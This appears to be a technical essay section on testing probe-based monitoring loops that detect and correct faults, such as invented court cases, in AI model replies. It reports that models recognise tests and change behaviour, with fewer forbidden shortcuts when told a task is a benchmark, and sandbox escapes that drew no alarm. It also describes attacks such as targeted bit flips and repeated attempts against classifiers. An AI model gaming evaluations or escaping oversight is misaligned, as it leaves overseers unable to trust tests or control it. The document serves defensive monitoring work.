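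Suppose 100,000 exchanges contain 150 faults, and an alarm is worthwhile if at least 5% of exchanges with a given score are faulty. The loop intervenes when the score exceeds 0.7 and prevents 80% of the faults it acts on. Reviewers then grade the final replies in the flagged exchanges.

| Probe score | Exchanges | Real faults | Real share | Faults that reviewers find | Apparent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
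| Above 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 50% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 40 | 10% | 8 | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 1,500 | 30 | 2% | no review | – |
| Below 0.5 | 98,000 | 30 | 0.03% | no review | – |

The threshold of 0.7 is right because 10% of exchanges just above it are faulty. But in the reviewers' data this share is 2%, so a developer who recalibrates on that data would raise the threshold to 0.9. The number of faults that reach users would then rise from 78 to 110, and the number that reviewers find would fall from 18 to 10. By the next recalibration, nobody would be reviewing exchanges that score between 0.7 and 0.9, so the developer would not discover the mistake.

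A better intervention makes the bias worse. If it prevented 95% of faults, only 2.5% of even the highest-scoring cases would show a fault, and the developer would switch the alarm off. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated the same effect with medical alerts. When the alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured detection rate was about 40% too low and the measured precision about 65% too low in relative terms, though the prediction model was as good as before.

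Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

true precision = observed precision + prevented faults / alarms

In the example, reviewers find 18 faults in 500 flagged exchanges, or 3.6%. The intervention prevented another 72, so the true rate is 18%. The developer has to learn the number of prevented faults from another source.

Recalibration can also push the threshold too low. Suppose a developer sets it at the 99% quantile of healthy scores, blocks everything above it, and leaves blocked exchanges out of the next calibration sample. Each recalibration then cuts off the top 1% of what is left. After ten recalibrations, the detector flags 10.5% of healthy traffic instead of 1%. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves a related result for averages, that mixing in data cut off from above by an earlier decision pulls the estimate below the true value.

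Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can move a model as far from the right one as its permitted settings allow, even if the population never changes. They suggest also using the inputs of the unlabelled cases, with upper and lower bounds on how likely each outcome is, and training for the worst case within these bounds. This keeps the model within a known distance of the right one, which shrinks as the bounds get tighter or more labels become available.

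Language models offer a simpler remedy that medicine lacks. The hidden copy that can expose a masked fault can also finish the reply without the correction, so reviewers can grade the result. If the loop rolled the reply back, the deleted text is already available. In the example, reviewers would then find all 90 faults above the threshold. The copy can't show what the user would have done with the answer or what an agent's action would have caused. Developers may have to rely on judgement to estimate these outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses medical experts' estimates of outcomes that treatment decisions had hidden.

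### Auditing unflagged exchanges and withholding interventions

Reviewing only flagged exchanges also makes the detection rate look like 100%, even though the detector in the table catches only 90 of 150 faults (60%). Finding the other 60 requires reviewing a random sample of unflagged exchanges.

A uniform sample finds very few faults when faults are rare. In the assistant with a million daily exchanges, 20 missed faults are spread over about 990,000 unflagged exchanges. Ten reviewers who together check 480 exchanges a day would find one about every 100 days. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting the results is more efficient. If reviewers examine 300 of the 1,500 exchanges with scores from 0.5 to 0.7, they find about 6 faults. Because they examined one in five, each fault counts as 5, which gives an estimate of 30 faults in that range.

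Faults with very low scores are still hard to find. A 1% sample of the 98,000 exchanges below 0.5 would probably contain no faults. Finding none would show only that the 98,000 exchanges contain fewer than about 300 faults, when the real number is 30. A language model could screen a larger random sample for the reviewers, but it may miss the same faults as the probe.

*Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) proposes keeping some patients longer when beds are free, which lets the hospital observe outcomes it would otherwise miss. A developer could similarly assign reviewers more random audits during quiet hours.

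The loop can measure how well the intervention works by withholding it from a random share of flagged exchanges. Audits of unflagged exchanges don't measure this. In the example, withholding the intervention from 50 of the 500 flagged exchanges would reveal about 9 faults, an estimated fault rate of 18% with a margin of error of about 11 points. Comparing this with the 3.6% found after intervention gives the number of prevented faults used in the correction formula. About 7 more faults would reach users because of the test.

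Ansari and colleagues object to this method in medicine because patients may be harmed without an alert that has become part of standard care. The objection applies equally to a loop that prevents dangerous answers. Withholding is easier to defend for low-stakes corrections, such as clamping a slight change of persona in a casual conversation. It is unsuitable for interventions that block misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If the loop withheld 5% of its interventions at random, an attacker who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once. A hidden copy is safer for studying those cases.

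### Drift in users and base rates

Users, faults and models all change after calibration, and the alarm rate is a poor guide to what has changed. If the assistant's faults rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 a day, total alarms rise by only 7%, from 10,079 to 10,790, because most alarms are still false. A harmless change in topics that raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.1% increases total alarms by more than that.

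Each case calls for a different response. If faults become ten times as common and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule lowers the required likelihood ratio from 10 to 1, so the developer should lower the threshold. Software that keeps the alarm rate constant would instead raise the threshold slightly. Changes in review practice can also complicate the diagnosis. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels can look like a real change in the relation between scores and faults.

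Good ranking can also hide drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model for six years after training. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily error in predicting the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Retraining every six months raised the AUROC to 0.893, and retraining every three months brought no further gain. A fault detector could likewise keep ranking exchanges well while its threshold becomes wrong.

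Frequent retraining is also risky if the cause of the drift is unknown. If a news story has caused a wave of harmless security questions, for example, the old threshold may be right again a week later. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating drift first and treating retraining as one option among several. It also recommends having limits set in advance for suspending a system and a plan for returning to the previous version.

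### When a probe survives a model update

A new model version can invalidate a probe even if users and faults stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them unchanged after 12 types of update. Quantisation, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases and made about one probe in seven unusable, with an AUROC below 0.70.

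| What the probe detects | Share of cases with a large drop | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High stakes | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Requests the model should refuse | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

For high stakes, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, while the detection rate at the strict threshold a loop would use fell by a median of 12 points.

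New probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly shifted the direction in which the model represents the distinction without removing the information. Duan also found a way to repair the old probes without labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In separate tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. That standard is too loose for a loop that acts on alarms, so the developer still needs to check the detection rate at the chosen threshold.

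Other results are more favourable. He et al. found that probes for harmful intent still reached an AUROC of about 0.99 after fine-tuning had taught the models to communicate in ciphers. The position of the probe may matter. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes that read the tokens of a text changed little after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. At the position where the model answers, even probes retrained on the post-trained model were less accurate in four of six model families. But Duan found larger losses for probes on the model's replies than for probes on the prompt, so no position can be assumed safe without testing.

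Duan recommends retesting every probe after any fine-tuning and spot-checking probes after quantisation. Probes for personal information should come first if time is short. The developer should also reset the threshold using healthy replies from the new model, even if the probe ranks cases as well as before, because a uniform shift in scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can multiply false alarms.

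## Testing the whole loop

Suppose the assistant's detector catches 80 of the 100 daily faults, a second check confirms 90% of those alarms, and the correction repairs 70% of the confirmed faults. The loop then repairs only about 50 faults a day (100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 50.4), even though each stage succeeds at least 70% of the time.

Even this estimate assumes that every part works as well inside the loop as it did in its own test. Developers often test a steering vector by applying it from the first token of a reply, but the loop applies it after an alarm, when an invented case name may already be in the text. Cheng, Gan and colleagues' loop scored 18 points higher with rollback than without it, using the same probes and steering directions. Testing the probes and the steering separately could not have predicted that gap. The parts can also interfere with each other, as when a correction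 lowers the probe score but leaves the fault in place.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| False alarms per reply | Healthy replies with at least one alarm, divided by all healthy replies |
| Missed faults | Faulty replies without an alarm, divided by all faulty replies |
| Detection delay | Tokens from the start of the fault to the alarm |
| Correction rate | Faults absent from the final reply, divided by all faults that raised an alarm |
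| Damage | Healthy replies that an intervention made worse, divided by all healthy replies with an intervention |
| Time to return to normal | Tokens from the end of the fault, or from a false alarm, until the loop stops intervening |

The probe's score can't show whether a correction worked, because the correction may have changed the score directly. A search of a legal database can verify court cases, but checking for deception may require a human reviewer who knows what information the model had.

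The correction rate also needs a comparison group, because some faults disappear when a model simply rewrites a passage. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, resampling alone reduced harmful replies by 18%. A developer should therefore continue each faulty reply several times from the point of the alarm, both with and without the correction, and attribute only the difference to the correction.

An average detection delay can hide slow alarms. If the average is 18 tokens but a tenth of alarms take more than 60, a 40-token hidden buffer lets part of the fault reach the user for at least that tenth. The 90th percentile is more useful for choosing the buffer's length. Developers should report the delay with the share of missed faults, because a detector that misses every subtle fault can have a very short average delay for the faults it does catch.

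### Four stages of testing

The usual order is to start with recorded data and let the loop act on real users only at the end.

| Failure | Replay | Shadow deployment | Fault injection | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms | On old traffic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Missed faults | If labelled | With audits | For injected types | With audits |
| Late alarms | If labelled | With audits | Yes | With audits |
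| Masking or chatter | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Damage to healthy replies | No | No | On test replies | Yes |
| Overloaded checks or reviewers | No | Yes | No | Only at small scale |
| Users or attackers who adapt | No | No | No | Yes, with time |

In a replay, the developer runs recorded exchanges through the model again and applies the detector to the activations. This avoids storing the original activations, which would take a lot of space. At 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, one layer of a 500-token reply fills 4 megabytes, and a day's million replies fill 4 terabytes. Replay also makes it easy to compare dozens of thresholds on the same text. That text should differ from the data used to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues, for example, chose thresholds on one distribution of prompts and tested them on others.

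Replay can't reveal masking, because the model wrote the rest of each recorded reply without the correction. After its first alarm, the detector is responding to text that the working loop would not have produced. If an earlier loop was already active when the developer recorded the traffic, the recording also lacks many of the faults that the earlier loop removed.

In a shadow deployment, the detector runs on live traffic and the software logs the action it would have taken, without taking it. This measures the false-alarm rate on current users, which a test on public data may not predict. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds for their earlier systems using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but they measured their final system's rate of 0.05% on production traffic in a shadow deployment. A shadow deployment also shows whether the second check can keep up at busy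 times. It doesn't show how attackers would respond, because they encounter no refusals to work around.

Masking, chatter and windup can first appear when the developer tests with deliberate faults and the actions switched on. The developer can run these tests on hidden copies of the model, without exposing any user to the faults.

In a limited release, engineers switch the loop on for a small share of accounts and compare them with the rest. They should assign whole accounts at random, so that an attacker can't resend a request until it lands in the unprotected group. Unlike earlier stages, the release can show whether users rephrase their questions after a correction or stop trusting good answers. But a release to 1% of the assistant's traffic covers 10,000 exchanges a day, with one fault on average, so collecting 50 faults would take about 50 days even if reviewers found every one. The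 release also can't show whether a fallback model could handle the load from all users.

OpenAI uses several of these methods to test its internal monitoring. In that system, activation probes flag suspicious cases, which go to a model-based reviewer and then to an investigative agent. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI adds simulated deployment to its methods for examining the models themselves.

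### Fault injection

In engineering, fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds. Engineers may connect a real flight computer to a simulated aircraft and overwrite one sensor signal, for example by freezing it, adding a slow drift or inserting spikes. They choose when the fault starts and ends, so they can measure exactly how long the system takes to detect it and how long it takes to return to normal. Simulation also lets them test failures that would destroy a real plant. Vyas and colleagues evaluated their process-plant supervisor entirely in simulation, on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

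The result of a test depends largely on which faults are injected. *LM-Fix* caught more than 97% of randomly injected bit flips, but attackers don't choose bits at random. *BitFlipScope* cites an attack that reduced the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 67.3% to 0% by flipping three chosen bits. Random injection measures protection against accidents but would almost never hit those three bits among the model's tens of billions, so a developer worried about attacks also has to search for the worst faults.

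For faults in behaviour, the simplest counterpart is a prompted fault, where the developer instructs the model to, for example, include an invented court case in its answer. This produces thousands of examples quickly, but the instruction also affects the activations, so the probe may detect the instruction instead of the invention. To avoid this, the developer can delete the instruction and let a fresh copy of the model continue from the faulty text. However, that copy didn't invent the case, so its activations may differ from those of a model that did.

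The developer can also train a copy of the model to have the fault, such as inventing a case whenever a question mentions a certain town. The copy then fabricates without being instructed to, and the developer knows which replies to check. The training may give this fault an unusually clear internal signal, which would make detection look easier than it is. It may also shift the activations enough to damage the probe, as fine-tuning did in many of Duan's tests, and so make detection look harder. To help separate the effect of the fault from that of the training, the developer can train a second copy on the same examples with real cases in place of the invented ones.

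The developer can also push the activations by adding α*v* to them from token 41 to token 80. This gives the most precise timing and suits tests of alarms, hold times and release. It is a poor test of detection if *v* comes from the probe, because the push then automatically raises the score, even if the text stays correct. A correction along the same direction would cancel the push exactly and appear to work perfectly. The direction *v* should come from separate data, and the push should be no larger than the differences that occur naturally.

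A natural fault has none of these artificial causes. Developers can collect faults that are closer to natural ones by asking many questions that tend to provoke fabrication, such as questions on points no court has decided, and keeping the replies in which the model invents a case without being told to. Even a few dozen of these provide a useful check on the injected faults. If the loop catches 95% of the inventions the model was told to make but only 60% of the natural ones, developers can still use the former to test rollback and release, but not to estimate how many faults the loop will miss.

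### When the model recognises a test

Models may also respond to the test itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

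A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative.

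Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that internal readouts in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but that Anthropic published little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. A developer therefore can't correct test results by a standard amount.

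If the model recognises that it is being tested, the activations the loop reads could change even if the model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose this recognition adds 0.5 to the raw probe score in 96% of injected faults but almost never in real traffic. With the bell curves used for CUSUM, the average score on faulty tokens would rise from 1 to about 1.5. The test would then show a delay of about 9 tokens, when the delay for real users is 18.

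A developer can expose this problem with a sham injection, which uses the same prompts, software and format as a real injection but leaves out the fault. If the loop raises an alarm on 5% of these sham cases and only 1% of live traffic, the test conditions are raising the score. This effect matters most for deception, where a model might behave well because it detects the test. It probably matters less for fabrication, since being tested doesn't give a model the case law it lacks.

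Test results also go out of date. AISI tested whether models could escape simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain an AI agent. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for models tested earlier. The monitor read only the agent's actions, so the result doesn't apply directly to probes. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

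### How many cases are enough

If the true false-alarm rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *n* independent healthy cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of about

*p* = 3 / *n*

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. To support a claim that the rate is at most 0.05%, the developer needs 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 healthy cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm raises the required number to about 9,500, and two raise it to about 12,600. A separate claim for each of five languages takes 6,000 clean cases in each language.

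A loop can fail this test even when its false alarm rate is within the limit. The cascade in the running example leaves 200 false alarms a day, a rate of 0.02%, so it would have only about a 30% chance of getting through 6,000 cases without one. A larger shadow sample is better. In 100,000 replies, the developer would expect about 20 false alarms, and finding exactly 20 would put the upper bound on the rate at 0.029%. Reviewers would only have to read the confirmed alarms, about 27 including the true ones.

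Missed faults are much harder to count, because someone would have to check about 500,000 randomly chosen replies to find 50 faults. Developers therefore inject faults or focus audits on replies with suspicious scores.

If the loop catches 40 of 50 faults, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Across that range, the assistant would miss 11 to 33 faults a day. If 28 of the 40 detected faults are absent from the final replies, the correction rate is 70%, with an interval from 55% to 82%. The loop as a whole then removes 56% of faults, with an interval from 42% to 69%. A test would need roughly 250 faults to narrow the interval for an 80% detection rate to about 5 points either way.

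These intervals account for sampling error, but not for a poor choice of test faults. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), AISI tested a language-model monitor on synthetic attacks, and the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Testing ten thousand faults from one generator would give a very narrow interval, but faults from another generator might give a result outside it.

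The 3/*n* rule does not apply to attackers, because they learn from each attempt. Paid testers made 569,000 attempts on the earlier, two-classifier cascade of Cunningham and colleagues without finding an attack that worked on all eight prohibited questions. If those attempts had been random, the rule would put the success rate below about 1 in 190,000. But experts outside the paid programme found such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort.

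### A specification for the running example

The assistant's specification covers only one kind of fault, a citation of a court decision that doesn't exist, and assumes that all 100 daily faults are of this kind. A false description of a real decision would need a different second check. The loop uses CUSUM instead of the three-in-a-row rule from the opening example. It rewrites text and doesn't edit activations, so an intervention can affect the probe only through the text.

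| Part | Setting | Test and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Raw score of a linear fabrication probe at every token, scaled to average 0 on healthy and 1 on faulty tokens | Replay of 250 natural fabrications on unfamiliar topics: the detector catches at least 80% |
| Persistence rule | CUSUM adds the score minus 0.5 at each token and never falls below zero | Faults with known starting points: 90% of alarms come within 30 tokens |
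| Threshold | A total of 9.2 at first, then the 99% quantile of the highest total in each healthy reply | Shadow deployment: alarms in at most 1.2% of replies, with separate figures for each language |
| Second check | Pause the reply and search a case-law database for the cited decision | The probe's own alarms: the search confirms at least 90% of true and at most 2% of false ones |
| Action | Delete back to 10 tokens before the estimated start of the fault, inside a hidden 40-token buffer, and rewrite with the search results | Closed-loop injection: 70% of confirmed faults disappear, and at most 5% of healthy replies with a rewrite get worse |
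| Limit | Two rewrites per reply, then a statement that the assistant found no decision; automatic rewriting stops above 100 confirmed alarms an hour | A pushed activation that keeps the alarm on, and a simulated database failure: both limits take effect |
| Release condition | The database contains every decision cited in the rewritten passage | A fault with a known end: normal operation resumes within 40 tokens, and a new fault just after release raises a new alarm |

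The pass marks are assumptions, like the base rate. If the scores of neighbouring tokens were independent, a height of 9.2 would cause a false alarm in about 0.8% of 500-token replies. Real scores are correlated, so the final height comes from measurement.

The hourly limit guards against a failure of the second check. Normally, the search confirms about 11 alarms an hour. If the database went down and returned no results, the loop would treat every cited decision as invented and confirm all of the probe's alarms, about 420 an hour. The limit would stop the rewriting within 15 minutes. Until an engineer restored the database, the assistant could add a note asking users to verify any case it cites.

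After a model update, the developer has to repeat the tests of the signal, persistence rule and threshold before switching the actions back on. The database search doesn't depend on the model's activations, but the developer has to retest it too, because a changed probe may raise false alarms on different cases, including real decisions missing from the database.
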